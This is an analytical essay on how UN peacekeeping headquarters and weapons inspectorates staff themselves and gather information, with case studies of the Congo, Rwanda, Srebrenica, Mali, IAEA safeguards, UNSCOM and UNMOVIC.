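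The United States warned strongly against moving fast, according to a United Nations (1998) summary of the debate. The European Union accepted the decision but said that lent staff had helped the UN develop the expertise it needed to keep people in the field safe (United Nations, 1998). The Assembly set a final deadline of 28 February 1999.

The Secretariat asked for 106 posts to replace the lent officers. According to United Nations budget committee records, about 36 of these still required serving military or police officers. The UN would pay them, but they would return to their national services afterwards and would have reason to care what their governments thought of them. The change made recruitment fairer and brought the payroll under UN control, but it did not give the UN its own body of career officers.

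The Brahimi panel's cost figures give some idea of the loss, because they include the lent officers as if the UN had paid them. Headquarters costs fell 22%, from $52.8 million in the year to June 1998 to $41 million the following year, while the budgets for operations fell 11%. Over the next two years the budgets for operations roughly tripled, but headquarters costs rose only 22%. The panel wrote that experience takes a long time to rebuild, as the department had "painfully learned in the past two years". It did not name the cause, but the lent officers left during those two years.

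The poorer states had a good case against lent staff, who gave rich governments extra influence over operations in which poorer countries' soldiers also served. The timing was more doubtful. The Assembly approved 400 support account posts in June 1998, which provided money for many replacements, but recruits hired through open competition needed time to learn the work.

### Changes since 2000

The department, now called the Department of Peace Operations, has a much larger military staff than in 2000. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) lists the department's posts for 2025, before the latest cuts. TRT World's *UN to cut quarter of peacekeepers worldwide amid funding shortfall* quotes an official who said that a quarter of all troops and police is 13,000 to 14,000 people, which implies a total of 52,000 to 56,000 in the field.

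| | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops and police in the field | 36,006 | About 52,000–56,000 |
| Military staff at headquarters | 32 officers | 129 posts |
| Troops and police per military post | About 1,125 | About 400–435 |
| Department posts paid from compulsory contributions | 404, including logistics | 453, without logistics |
| Share of those posts on the support account | About 7 in 8 | 94% |

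The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the 129 posts may include clerical staff and the 32 did not. Still, member states evidently accepted that the military office was too small. The department also has more than 100 posts for the rule of law and security institutions, whereas the panel had found nobody in the UN responsible for planning that part of an operation.

Member states did not make the funding more secure. In 2025 the regular budget paid for only 27 of the department's posts, and the support account paid for 426. Another 112 depended on voluntary contributions, though none of these posts were in the military office. Such contributions could lead to the same complaint that was made about lent officers, since governments that can afford to give extra money can choose which work it supports.

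The UN had also not settled how many people a headquarters needs. In 2023 the General Assembly asked for a method of linking headquarters support to the needs of the missions, and the Secretariat began a review in January 2024 (United Nations press release on the support account). The department also seems to have had few people to spare for long-term thinking. It asked for $480,000 to hire temporary staff for a review of the future of peace operations, which the Secretary-General submitted in August 2026.

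### UN operational control

A larger headquarters can give better orders, but it cannot make national contingents obey them. In UN operations this is because governments remain responsible for the pay and discipline of the troops they lend, and the UN holds only a limited authority usually called operational control.

Suppose a UN force commander orders a battalion to defend a town, and its colonel calls his defence ministry, which tells him to stay where he is. He will probably stay, although UN rules forbid it, because his government, unlike the UN, can end his career. The town may fall before officials in New York settle the matter with his government. Other units are affected too, because a commander who expects some contingents to refuse will give the dangerous work to those that will accept it.

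Adebajo (2026) writes in *The crisis in global peacekeeping* that UN troops often refuse dangerous missions to protect people at risk, although they are better resourced than African regional forces. Governments understandably want some control over their troops, because they must explain any deaths to the public at home. The Brahimi panel thought governments had become less willing to accept casualties after the difficult missions of the mid-1990s.

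The panel proposed that governments with troops in an operation attend the Secretariat's briefings to the Council on any change in the use of force. It also proposed that the Council leave a resolution for a large operation in draft until governments had firmly promised the troops. Both steps might reveal objections earlier, when planners could still look for other units, but they would take more staff time because someone has to consult each government.

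### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Peacekeeping operations had nearly 70,000 military, police and civilian personnel in July 2025 (UN News, 2025). Adebajo counted 44,896 peacekeepers by March 2026, though he may not have included civilians.

Unpaid contributions were the main cause of the cuts to UN peacekeeping missions. In October 2025 the Secretary-General told missions to cut spending by 15% of their annual budgets, which meant about 25% fewer personnel (Global Issues' *Funding crisis forces deep cuts to UN peacekeeping missions* (2025)). Their tasks stayed the same. The personnel cut was larger because the missions had little time to make it. The budget year had begun in July, so saving 15% of a year's money meant cutting about 20% of what was left. *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained*, on the blog casquebleu, explains that this was a response to a shortage of cash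 and not a budget cut.

The UN then built lower spending into its peacekeeping budget. In May 2026 a UN finance official told the General Assembly's budget committee that missions had found $387 million in lasting savings for the coming year (UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 30th plenary meeting* (2026)). In July the Assembly approved $5.1 billion for peacekeeping, 10% less than the year before, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026).

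The UN cut 2,900 jobs from its regular budget on 1 January 2026. Few of them can have been in the Department of Peace Operations, which had only 27 posts on that budget. But the Secretary-General's *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (United Nations, September 2025) also covered the support account, which pays for nearly all of the military staff. If the military office lost 19% of its posts, the share that the Secretary-General proposed cutting from the regular budget, it would have about 105 left. That is about one for every 430 of the 45,000 peacekeepers in the field, much the same ratio as before the cuts. The ratio would not reflect the added strain on planners, who must redesign every mission that loses a quarter of its people.

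The United States pays more than 26% of the peacekeeping budget and China nearly 24%. TRT World reports that the United States owed over $2.8 billion when the UN announced the withdrawals. A permanent member that opposes an operation can veto its renewal, but must then defend the veto in public. It can also pay late and leave the Secretary-General to decide which troops to withdraw.

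## Independent information in military operations

A headquarters with plenty of officers will still give bad orders if it does not know what is happening in the field. The parties to a conflict often have reasons to mislead the UN, and the states with the best intelligence services decide what to share with it. The UN has sometimes collected its own information, with mixed success. In Rwanda in 1994 and at Srebrenica in 1995, it also failed to stop mass killing that some of its own personnel had reason to fear would happen.

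### Why the UN avoided the word "intelligence"

In 1960 Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld refused to support a permanent UN intelligence agency, saying the UN "must have clean hands". According to *Intelligence and Peacekeeping* (Dorn and Bell, 1995), UN officials worried that member states might accuse the UN of violating their sovereignty. They were also worried because spies often use theft, bribery and eavesdropping, which were part of the conflicts the UN was trying to settle. Many governments also opposed the Secretary-General's growing authority, and a spying scandal would have helped their case.

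This reluctance did little harm in most operations, though the Congo was the major exception. *United Nations Peacekeeping Intelligence* points out that Cold War peacekeepers mostly monitored ceasefires that national armies had already accepted.

### The Military Information Branch in the Congo

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks its army had mutinied and the mining province of Katanga had declared its own independence, with Belgian support. The UN sent a force that grew to about 20,000 people. In Katanga it faced an army of just under 10,000 men, led by about 500 foreign mercenaries.

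For more than half a year, the UN force in the Congo had no intelligence organisation. Hammarskjöld admitted that this was a serious handicap, but his civilian officials thought a peacekeeping force should not have such an organisation. They changed their minds in early 1961, when the Security Council allowed the force to use arms to prevent civil war. Several countries had embassies and intelligence officers in the Congo, and many had voted for the operation, but none would share its intelligence with the UN.

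Memos asked staff not to call the new Military Information Branch "intelligence", but its first two chiefs signed themselves "Chief of Military Intelligence". In March 1962 the branch had nine officers at headquarters. Some had no intelligence training, and not all spoke both English and French. After a reorganisation that spring, the UN added radio and photography specialists, and by September it had 27 intelligence officers in the provinces and with the brigades.

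Radio interception was the most productive source. An Ethiopian battalion commander had started it on his own initiative, with a shop-bought receiver and a local man who translated Swahili into French. By May 1962 the UN was listening to the Katangese army's network 24 hours a day, and in one month it intercepted 382 messages. Katangese officers sent even very sensitive information uncoded. A UN code-breaker, Ulric Lindencrona, solved one of their simpler ciphers but never the one that all their units used. In December 1962 an intercept revealed an order to bomb the airfield at Elisabethville, Katanga's capital, which set off the final UN advance into the province.

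Photography took much longer to organise. In September 1961 a single Katangese jet almost paralysed the UN troops, and the branch had no good way to find out how many more jets Katanga had. Its only suitable aircraft were two Indian bombers, whose cameras could point only straight down. Other crews took snapshots through the windows of transport planes. Sweden sent two reconnaissance aircraft and a team of photo analysts in November 1962.

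The branch also questioned prisoners and people seeking asylum with the UN, and conducted about 300 interrogations by March 1962. The best witness may have been a Katangese government clerk who had paid the mercenaries' salaries and could identify and locate several dozen of them. Informants included workers in the Elisabethville post office. One source led UN troops to a warehouse with 40 to 50 aircraft engines.

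Informants could also be badly wrong. Two people separately heard that Katanga had assembled 20 to 30 jets at one airfield. The Swedish photographs suggested a much weaker air force, and the UN advance confirmed this. Several kinds of source were therefore valuable even when one was poor, because analysts could check each against the others.

The branch gave the UN facts that neither the parties to the conflict nor the great powers had supplied, but its officers and aircraft still belonged to member states. When the force commander wanted information from neighbouring countries, the branch chose a French-speaking Canadian officer. The head of the Canadian contingent refused to release him without approval from Ottawa, which the head thought unlikely, and the branch found nobody else. Sweden was a more dependable contributor, probably because it had little at stake in Katanga.

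In September 1962, when Lindencrona was reading Katangese codes, Hammarskjöld's successor, U Thant, wrote to the force commander that the UN's limitations in gathering information were "inherent in the very nature of the United Nations". Katanga's secession ended in January 1963, and within months headquarters had cut the branch's staff and merged it with the operations staff. Radio monitoring also ended.

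### Rwanda: the January cable

In August 1993 the Rwandan government and the Rwandese Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel movement, signed a peace agreement, and the UN Security Council sent a peacekeeping force to help carry it out. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists organised the murder of about 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Five years later the Secretary-General appointed three outsiders, including a former Swedish prime minister, Ingvar Carlsson, to investigate the UN's conduct. They had full access to the UN's files, and their report quotes enough cables to show who knew what and when.

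On 11 January 1994 the force commander, General Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York about an informant who trained men for the Interahamwe, a militia linked to the president's party. According to the informant, the militia had trained 1,700 men and spread them around the capital, Kigali, in groups of 40. He had orders to register every Tutsi in the city and suspected that the purpose was to kill them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. The militia also planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the strongest in the force. The informant offered to lead UN troops to a store of at least 135 weapons if they protected his family. Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours, though he warned that it might be a trap.

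Kofi Annan then headed the peacekeeping department, and his deputy, Iqbal Riza, signed the replies. They first told the mission to do nothing until it had guidance, then ruled that a raid would exceed its mandate. They had some basis for this ruling, because the Council had dropped a proposal that UN troops help recover weapons and had allowed them only to contribute to security in a weapons-free area "established by the parties". Annan and Riza instructed Dallaire and the mission's political head, Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana and brief the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States.

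The UN had in effect told the suspects what it knew and left them to investigate themselves. Habyarimana denied any knowledge, promised to investigate and never reported back. The chairman of his party reportedly responded by having weapons handed out faster.

Annan and Riza did not brief the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, and nobody told the Security Council. Carlsson's inquiry accepted their cautious reading of the mandate, but said that once they had decided it did not allow a raid, they should have told the Council how dangerous this weakness in the mandate was. The Charter gives the Secretary-General the power to warn the Council of such a threat, but of the more than one hundred conflicts in which Dorn (2010) counts Secretaries-General intervening, only in the Congo in 1960 did the intervention begin with the use of that power.

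The warnings continued in February, when Booh Booh reported nightly grenade attacks and political and ethnic killings, and the mission again asked for permission to search for weapons. On 17 February its own intelligence officer named members of a death squad who planned to murder the politician Landoald Ndasingwa and the judge Joseph Kavaruganda. The mission put armed guards at both men's homes. On 7 April, according to the families, the guards at one house ran away and those at the other stood by. Soldiers shot Ndasingwa and took Kavaruganda away, and nobody saw him again.

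The situation was less clear at the time than it looks now from these documents. In late February Booh Booh wrote that he had no compelling evidence that the latest killings were ethnically motivated, and Dallaire told the ambassadors much the same on 2 March. The mission could collect alarming reports but had few people who could work out what the reports meant as a whole.

### Was information or will missing in Rwanda?

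Unknown attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane on 6 April, and the killing began within hours. On 8 April Dallaire and Booh Booh described a planned campaign of terror that included the massacre of Tutsi. Rwandan soldiers had murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on 7 April. Belgium withdrew its contingent, as the informant had said the militia wanted, and then lobbied the Council to withdraw the other peacekeepers.

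On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut the force from about 2,500 to about 270, and acknowledged in the resolution that thousands of civilians had died. Eight days later Boutros-Ghali estimated that about 200,000 people had died and asked the Council to reconsider. On 17 May it authorised a new force with a planned strength of 5,500, but governments were slow to offer troops, and on 19 June the force still had only 503.

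After the first days, the Council mainly lacked the will to act. The inquiry thought that 2,500 soldiers should have been able to stop or at least limit the early massacres, but it had in mind a better force than the one in Kigali. Most of Dallaire's units had enough drinking water for only one or two days, and the Bangladeshi contingent soon stopped responding to his orders. If the Council had immediately decided to reinforce him, it might have saved a great many people. Ordering the existing troops to fight would have been much riskier.

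It is harder to say what would have happened if the whole Council had seen the January cable. The United States had originally suggested sending only 100 people to Rwanda, and the recent deaths of its soldiers in Somalia had made it warier still. The United States, Belgium and France already knew the substance of the cable through their ambassadors. Belgium's foreign minister asked for a stronger mandate in February, but the inquiry found no sign that anyone took this seriously.

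Members such as Nigeria and New Zealand, which later pressed for stronger action, did not have the cable. Several elected members first understood the nature of the killing from private aid and human rights groups. If they had had the cable in January, they could have argued for a stronger mandate while the force was still intact. They might have won permission to seize weapons, though probably not many more troops.

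### Srebrenica: an attack that the UN could see

In April 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the Security Council declared the besieged, mainly Muslim town of Srebrenica a "safe area". It later added five other places. UN troops had a mandate to "deter attacks" on these areas, but the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) estimates that up to 20,000 people were killed in and around them. Annan, who submitted the report as Secretary-General, had run the peacekeeping department for much of the war. He was therefore partly judging his own work, but he accepted a share of the blame and published material from classified files.

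In 1993, UN commanders estimated they would need about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks on the safe areas. The Security Council chose a "light option" of about 7,600, which relied on the parties' cooperation and the threat of NATO air strikes. By July 1995, Srebrenica's garrison was a few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers. The Stimson Center's *The Brahimi Report and the Future of UN Peace Operations* (2003) lists the safe areas among the Council measures that gave vulnerable people false hopes.

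The UN knew from the first day that the town was under attack. According to the UN's chronology, Bosnian Serb forces attacked a Dutch observation post on 6 July, and the Dutch asked for air support. On 8 July their superiors discouraged another request, and the Serbs overran the post. On 9 July the UN warned the Serbs to stop. On 10 July the Serbs ignored the warning, and the UN put off using aircraft. On 11 July, after more confusion about air support, the town fell. Serb forces deported the women and children and, over the following days, murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

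UN officers knew much less about what the Serbs intended. An attack to take a road and an attack to take the whole town can look alike for several days, and few people seem to have expected a massacre on this scale. Mass executions began on 14 July, but reports of atrocities started to appear only on 16 July.

National intelligence services may have known more than the UN, which had no aircraft or satellites to check for itself. In August the United States showed the Council aerial photographs, taken in July, of what appeared to be mass graves. Nobody has established publicly whether any government understood such pictures in time, or knew of the Serb plan beforehand and kept it from the UN.

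### The dual key

NATO aircraft could attack only if the UN and NATO both approved, an arrangement known as the "dual key". A Dutch request had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo to Zagreb, where senior UN officials decided whether to give the UN's approval.

The UN had a good reason to want a veto. Its soldiers were scattered across Serb-held territory, and after NATO bombed targets near Sarajevo in May 1995, Serb forces took hundreds of them hostage. A NATO commander acting alone might have endangered them without being accountable for their safety. But the arrangement also allowed one hesitant official in either organisation to stop a strike, and the Serbs could influence the UN's decision by threatening its troops. When NATO planes dropped bombs on 11 July, the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners, and the strikes ended.

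Better information about Serb movements would probably not have led the officials in Zagreb to authorize air power, since they already knew that the Serbs were advancing. They feared for 30 captured soldiers, but they might reasonably have decided differently if they had known that the Serbs would kill thousands of the men of Srebrenica.

Later in July, governments met in London and agreed on a tougher approach. The UN's authority to approve air strikes passed from its civilian envoy to its military commander. When a shell killed civilians at a Sarajevo market in late August, NATO began a bombing campaign that lasted for weeks. The UN's ability to collect information had not changed much, but governments had become more willing to use force and fewer people could stop it.

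### Attempts to do better

In 2000, the Brahimi panel proposed an analysis secretariat to serve all the United Nations departments concerned with peace and security. The German institute Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (2001) expected it to be most useful to the new task forces for individual operations. Member states refused to create it and also rejected a smaller version. Some developing countries suspected that the secretariat would become an intelligence service that watched them.

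The panel also called for better intelligence in the field, and governments let this pass almost without comment. The Stimson Center suggests that they found it hard to oppose field intelligence in public when their own soldiers might die without it, or to support it when the word "intelligence" made other members uneasy. Their silence left commanders free to build what they needed. The UN's later progress on intelligence came mostly in its missions rather than at its New York headquarters.

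From the mid-2000s, missions set up joint mission analysis centres, where civilians, police and soldiers study reports from the whole mission. In one of the better results, the centre in Haiti used informants and aerial pictures to find gang leaders in 2006 and 2007, and UN troops and police arrested many of them. The operation also had the support of Haiti's president and troops willing to carry it out, which helped at least as much as the analysis.

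The most ambitious attempt was in Mali, where from 2014 the Netherlands and other European countries provided an intelligence unit, the All Sources Information Fusion Unit, with its own analysts and surveillance drones. It gave the mission skills that few UN forces have had. But it often wrote long studies of politics and society when the force commander wanted to know where the next attack would come. The Europeans also kept much of their material on a secure network that most African contingents could not use, although those contingents suffered most of the casualties. The UN merged the unit into the mission's ordinary intelligence staff in 2017.

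Mali's government could also limit what the mission saw, because the UN needed its permission to fly even UN-owned drones. The government restricted UN flights, including drone flights, and in 2023 it told the mission to leave.

After more than 50 years of using euphemisms for intelligence, the UN adopted its first policy on "peacekeeping-intelligence" in 2017 and revised it in 2019. The policy forbids clandestine work, and Dorn and Bell had similarly argued that the UN should never disguise what it is doing. Dorn's *The Cloak and the Blue Beret* places methods on a scale from white (permitted by the UN) to black (prohibited), with a large grey area in between that would presumably include paying an informant. The policy sets out who should collect and share information, but it cannot make a contingent share what its government wants to withhold.

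### Not collecting, not passing on and not acting

These cases involve three different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A body that collects too little information is surprised by things that a camera or a radio receiver would have revealed. In December 1961, UN jets hit a hospital at Shinkolobwe in Katanga during a raid on an airfield that nobody had photographed for the pilots. Analysts with too little information also assume the worst because they cannot rule it out. In May 1962 the Congo branch wrote that it had to treat the Katangese air force as dangerous because it lacked complete information. Collecting too little is often the easiest fault to correct, and in Katanga two Swedish aircraft largely corrected it within weeks.

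Crucial information that the UN collects does not always reach the person making the decision. In April 1961, a Congolese minister under UN escort threatened that the UN would disarm the local troops. The escorts did not report this to anyone who might have seen the danger. The next evening those troops attacked the UN garrison at Port Francqui, and 47 people died, according to UN records. In August 1993, a UN human rights expert published a report that raised the possibility of genocide in Rwanda. Dallaire led a survey team there about a week later without knowing about the report. He told the inquiry that it would have made him reconsider how many troops to ask for.

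Staff can keep information from the council they report to, and an outsider may find the evidence only years later because it is in the paperwork. Senior staff restrict who can read a cable, or officials brief a council on work they do not do themselves. Staff also drop requests between drafts. In March 1994 the mission in Rwanda asked for 48 more military observers, but the final report to the Council left out the request. Staff may do this because they expect a refusal. Dallaire's team had estimated that Rwanda needed 4,500 troops, but the Secretariat asked for 2,548 because it did not think the Council would agree to more. The Brahimi panel advised telling the Council "what it needs to know, not what it wants to hear".

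A body that does not want to act often asks for more information. In early May 1994, when the killing in Rwanda was on television, the United States suggested sending a Security Council team to the region to find out more. Several governments avoided the word "genocide", partly because it would have put pressure on them to respond. African governments had a legitimate reason to ask who would equip and pay for their troops before promising any, since the soldiers could not have deployed without an answer. A government's question is probably an excuse if no plausible answer would change its decision.

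More information can make inaction more embarrassing, though it does not directly create the will to act. The Council reversed its decision on Rwanda in less than four weeks, probably in large part because public evidence of the massacres was growing. However, the vote required little of its members, and most UN members never offered any troops or equipment.

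## Weapons inspectorates: own inspectors and borrowed intelligence

Collecting information is the main task of a weapons inspectorate, whereas for UN peacekeepers it was a secondary task that many governments distrusted. States usually accept inspectors by treaty, though Iraq accepted them in 1991 because it had lost a war. The inspectors have to find out whether a government's account of its weapons and materials is true, knowing that the government may be lying.

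The largest inspectorate belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all parties except the five permanent members of the Security Council promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. These checks, called safeguards, now apply in 192 states, according to IAEA evaluator Madden in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*.

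### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin with a declaration. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, reports them to the IAEA, and supplies the design of each plant. Inspectors then check the accounts of each plant with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends with 518 kg. It should have 520 kg, so 2 kg is unaccounted for. Small differences are normal, because nobody can measure powders and liquids exactly. The IAEA compares the difference with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb (8 kg for plutonium). But if a large plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth, even if nobody has taken any.

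Inspectors therefore also monitor the material between visits, using numbered seals on containers and cameras that keep recording. If a seal is intact and the recording shows nobody moving the container, they do not need to measure the contents again. In 2023 the IAEA checked 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras, and received data remotely from 165 facilities.

During a visit, inspectors check the accounts against what is in the building, and the building against its declared design. According to NTI, an American non-profit, the IAEA can also call a special inspection if it considers a state's information inadequate. How often inspectors visit depends partly on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, which needs little further processing, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

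IAEA inspectors measure radiation on site and take samples for laboratories to analyze. In 2023 they collected 565 samples of nuclear material and 600 environmental samples, mostly by wiping surfaces with a cloth. The IAEA has its own laboratory but also relies on national ones. Borrowed help is much safer when the lender doesn't know which case it is working on, so the IAEA removes labels that would show where a sample came from. It can also send parts of the same sample to different countries. Together, these steps make it hard for any one government to distort a result.

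Analysts in Vienna then combine the accounts, inspection results, samples and other information on each state, and the IAEA publishes its conclusions once a year.

### Correct and complete declarations

A state's declaration can be correct but incomplete. Inspectors can weigh every container it lists and still miss a secret plant, because they use the declaration to decide where to go.

The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect this difference. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful use in 75 of 190 states, none of which had nuclear weapons. For another 92, it concluded only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. It had not finished looking for undeclared material and activities in 61 of these, and the other 31 had not accepted the stronger inspection rules that would help it look. It drew no conclusion for 15 states whose agreements, written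 for countries with little or no nuclear material, suspend most of the usual checks. The other eight states, including the five recognised nuclear powers, had put only selected facilities or materials under safeguards.

Chemical weapons inspectors have the same difficulty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026) reported visits to eight undeclared locations in Syria, more than twelve years after Syria's first declaration.

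### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the material where it should have been. But after Israel bombed one of the reactors in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, which eventually employed thousands of people. Some of them worked at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely visit.

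The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never used this power to search for an undeclared site. It also had little idea where to look, because it depended on what Iraq told it. Governments with intelligence services did not do much better. When the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than 20.

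The inspections were also too infrequent to protect the declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to remove the highly enriched fuel from its reactors and turn it into a bomb. Inspectors came about every six months, so Iraq hoped to finish much of the work before they noticed, but the war interrupted the plan.

After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range over 150 km. Inspectors gained the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991, American satellite pictures showed Iraqis moving large equipment between sites. IAEA inspectors followed and photographed trucks carrying parts of enrichment machines, while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in early July. The inspectors had used the satellite pictures to decide where to go,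 but Iraq could have explained away a satellite picture of some large discs under a cover much more easily than photographs taken from the roadside.

### What the IAEA gained after 1991

In 1992 the IAEA's governing board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites and use information from other governments to decide where to go. North Korea refused such a demand the following year.

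The IAEA also began to take environmental samples. Enriching uranium releases particles too small to see, which settle on walls, machines and clothes. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can find the particles on it and measure how highly the uranium was enriched. Removing a machine is much easier than removing every particle it left behind, so samples can reveal work that a state has already stopped and hidden.

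Commercial satellites gave the IAEA another source of images. In 1991 it depended on the United States for pictures of Iraq, but in 2023 it acquired 1,768 commercial images. It no longer has to ask an intelligence service each time it wants to look at a building, although a company can refuse to sell, and a government can pressure it to refuse.

The largest legal change was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and all the buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can also visit places outside the routine inspections at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*. They made 149 such visits in 2019, about 5% of all verifications. Even a few visits may deter cheating,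 because the state does not know which building the inspectors will choose.

The protocol would probably have exposed the secret work at Tuwaitha, since inspectors were already visiting the site and could have asked to see neighbouring buildings. It would have helped less with plants elsewhere in Iraq, because inspectors would still have needed a reason to go there. The protocol was in force in 142 states by the end of 2023, but a government that plans to cheat has a good reason not to join.

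### UNSCOM

The Security Council left Iraq's nuclear programme to the IAEA and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the other weapons. Its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, had a small office in New York and borrowed most of what he needed. Governments lent him inspectors, including weapons scientists and intelligence officers, and usually kept paying their salaries. The United States provided a U-2 spy plane and its pilots, and several governments shared intelligence.

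UNSCOM used these borrowed means to supervise the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It also checked records against wreckage and accounted for all but two of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union.

The discovery of Iraq's biological weapons shows how inspectors can test whether a declaration is complete. Iraq claimed to have done only some defensive research. But UNSCOM learned from governments and suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, in a single year. Iraqi hospitals could have used only a small part of this, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. A month later Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed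 over a huge collection of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with these agents.

Kamel told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991. UNSCOM could not confirm this, because Iraq had carried out much of the destruction secretly and kept poor records. Iraq had also lied so often that inspectors had good reason to doubt an account that suited it.

Iraq continued to hide documents, so UNSCOM began to intercept the radio messages of the security forces it suspected of moving them. It needed American, British and Israeli help for this. In early 1999, the *Boston Globe* and the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had also used UNSCOM to spy for its own purposes. According to the *Post*, American technicians had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's system of remote cameras without telling UNSCOM. Ekéus's successor, the Australian diplomat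 Richard Butler, denied that he had allowed the commission to serve any country's intelligence agencies, though if the *Post* was right, he may not have known about the equipment.

By then UNSCOM's inspections had ended. Iraq stopped cooperating in stages during 1998, and Butler reported this to the Council in December. He withdrew his staff hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Many of the targets were security and command buildings, which convinced Iraq's supporters that the inspectors had been choosing targets. It is still unclear how much the planners used UNSCOM's information. Iraq did not let inspectors back for almost four years, except for IAEA visits to its declared nuclear material.

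The spying made Iraq's complaints much more believable and weakened UNSCOM in the Council, where China, France and Russia already wanted to replace it. The spying did not cause Iraq's obstruction of inspections, which had begun in 1991.

### UNMOVIC

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its head was Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who had run the IAEA when it missed Iraq's secret programme. UNMOVIC employed its inspectors on UN contracts and paid them from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, so governments did not have to pay their salaries. Blix accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

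UNMOVIC had almost three years to recruit and train people before Iraq let it in under threat of invasion. By late January 2003 it had 260 staff from 60 countries in Iraq, including about 100 inspectors. The others flew aircraft, interpreted, and provided security and medical care. Blix told the Security Council that all of them served the United Nations and reported to no one else.

Between 27 November 2002 and mid-March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited. The IAEA inspected nuclear sites separately. The inspectors' findings were quite different from what the American government believed. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led organisation of more than 1,000 people, spent well over a year determining whether the inspectors or the government had been right.

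| | American intelligence estimate, October 2002 | UN inspectors, by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme | No evidence that it was | The programme had ended in 1991 |
| Chemical | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | A few empty warheads; some old stocks unaccounted for | Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991, apart from some stray old munitions |
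| Biological | An active programme, with mobile laboratories | No evidence of production; some anthrax unaccounted for | Iraq had destroyed its weapons by 1992 and later abandoned the programme |
| Missiles | A few dozen long-range missiles, and work on new ones | One new type exceeded the permitted range; Iraq destroyed about 70 of them | No old long-range missiles left, but plans for new ones |

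The inspectors were closer to the truth on every row. But they did not claim that Iraq had disarmed, because they could not account for some of the weapons it had made before 1991. Blix told the Council in February that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he did not rule it out. The American and British governments tended to treat unaccounted-for weapons as hidden ones, which was an understandable suspicion given Iraq's record, but not evidence.

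The inspectors were particularly good at testing claims that intelligence services had passed on. In February 2003, the IAEA received documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its staff soon established that they were forgeries, partly by looking up the officials named in them. One letter bore the name of a minister who had left office years before its date. That same month, UNMOVIC inspectors checked an Iraqi defector's story that Secretary of State Colin Powell had used at the Security Council days earlier. The defector had said that trucks carrying mobile biological laboratories drove in and out of a site near Baghdad. The inspectors found a solid wall where he had described an entrance, and no trace of biological agents.

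### Comparing the two commissions

The two commissions faced very different tests, so their records are weak evidence that UN-paid inspectors did better than lent ones. UNSCOM dealt with a government that had many weapons and tried to hide them, and its inspectors found most of them. UNMOVIC looked for weapons that did not exist. More than 200,000 foreign troops were also gathering near Iraq, which usually gave UNMOVIC's inspectors immediate access. Nobody knows whether UNMOVIC would have found a well-hidden stockpile.

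UNSCOM gained speed and rare skills by borrowing staff from governments. Few people know what a biological weapons factory looks like from the inside, and most of them work for governments. Ekéus could send such people to Iraq within weeks of the war. But the borrowed staff had two employers, and UNSCOM's leaders could not be sure which one a staff member was working for at any given time.

UNMOVIC gave up some of these connections and avoided any comparable scandal. It could also correct governments that wanted a different answer, including those that supplied its aircraft and some of its tips. To do the same, officers on loan would have had to contradict the people who paid them. But UNMOVIC needed years to prepare, and it had that time only because Iraq was refusing to let inspectors in.

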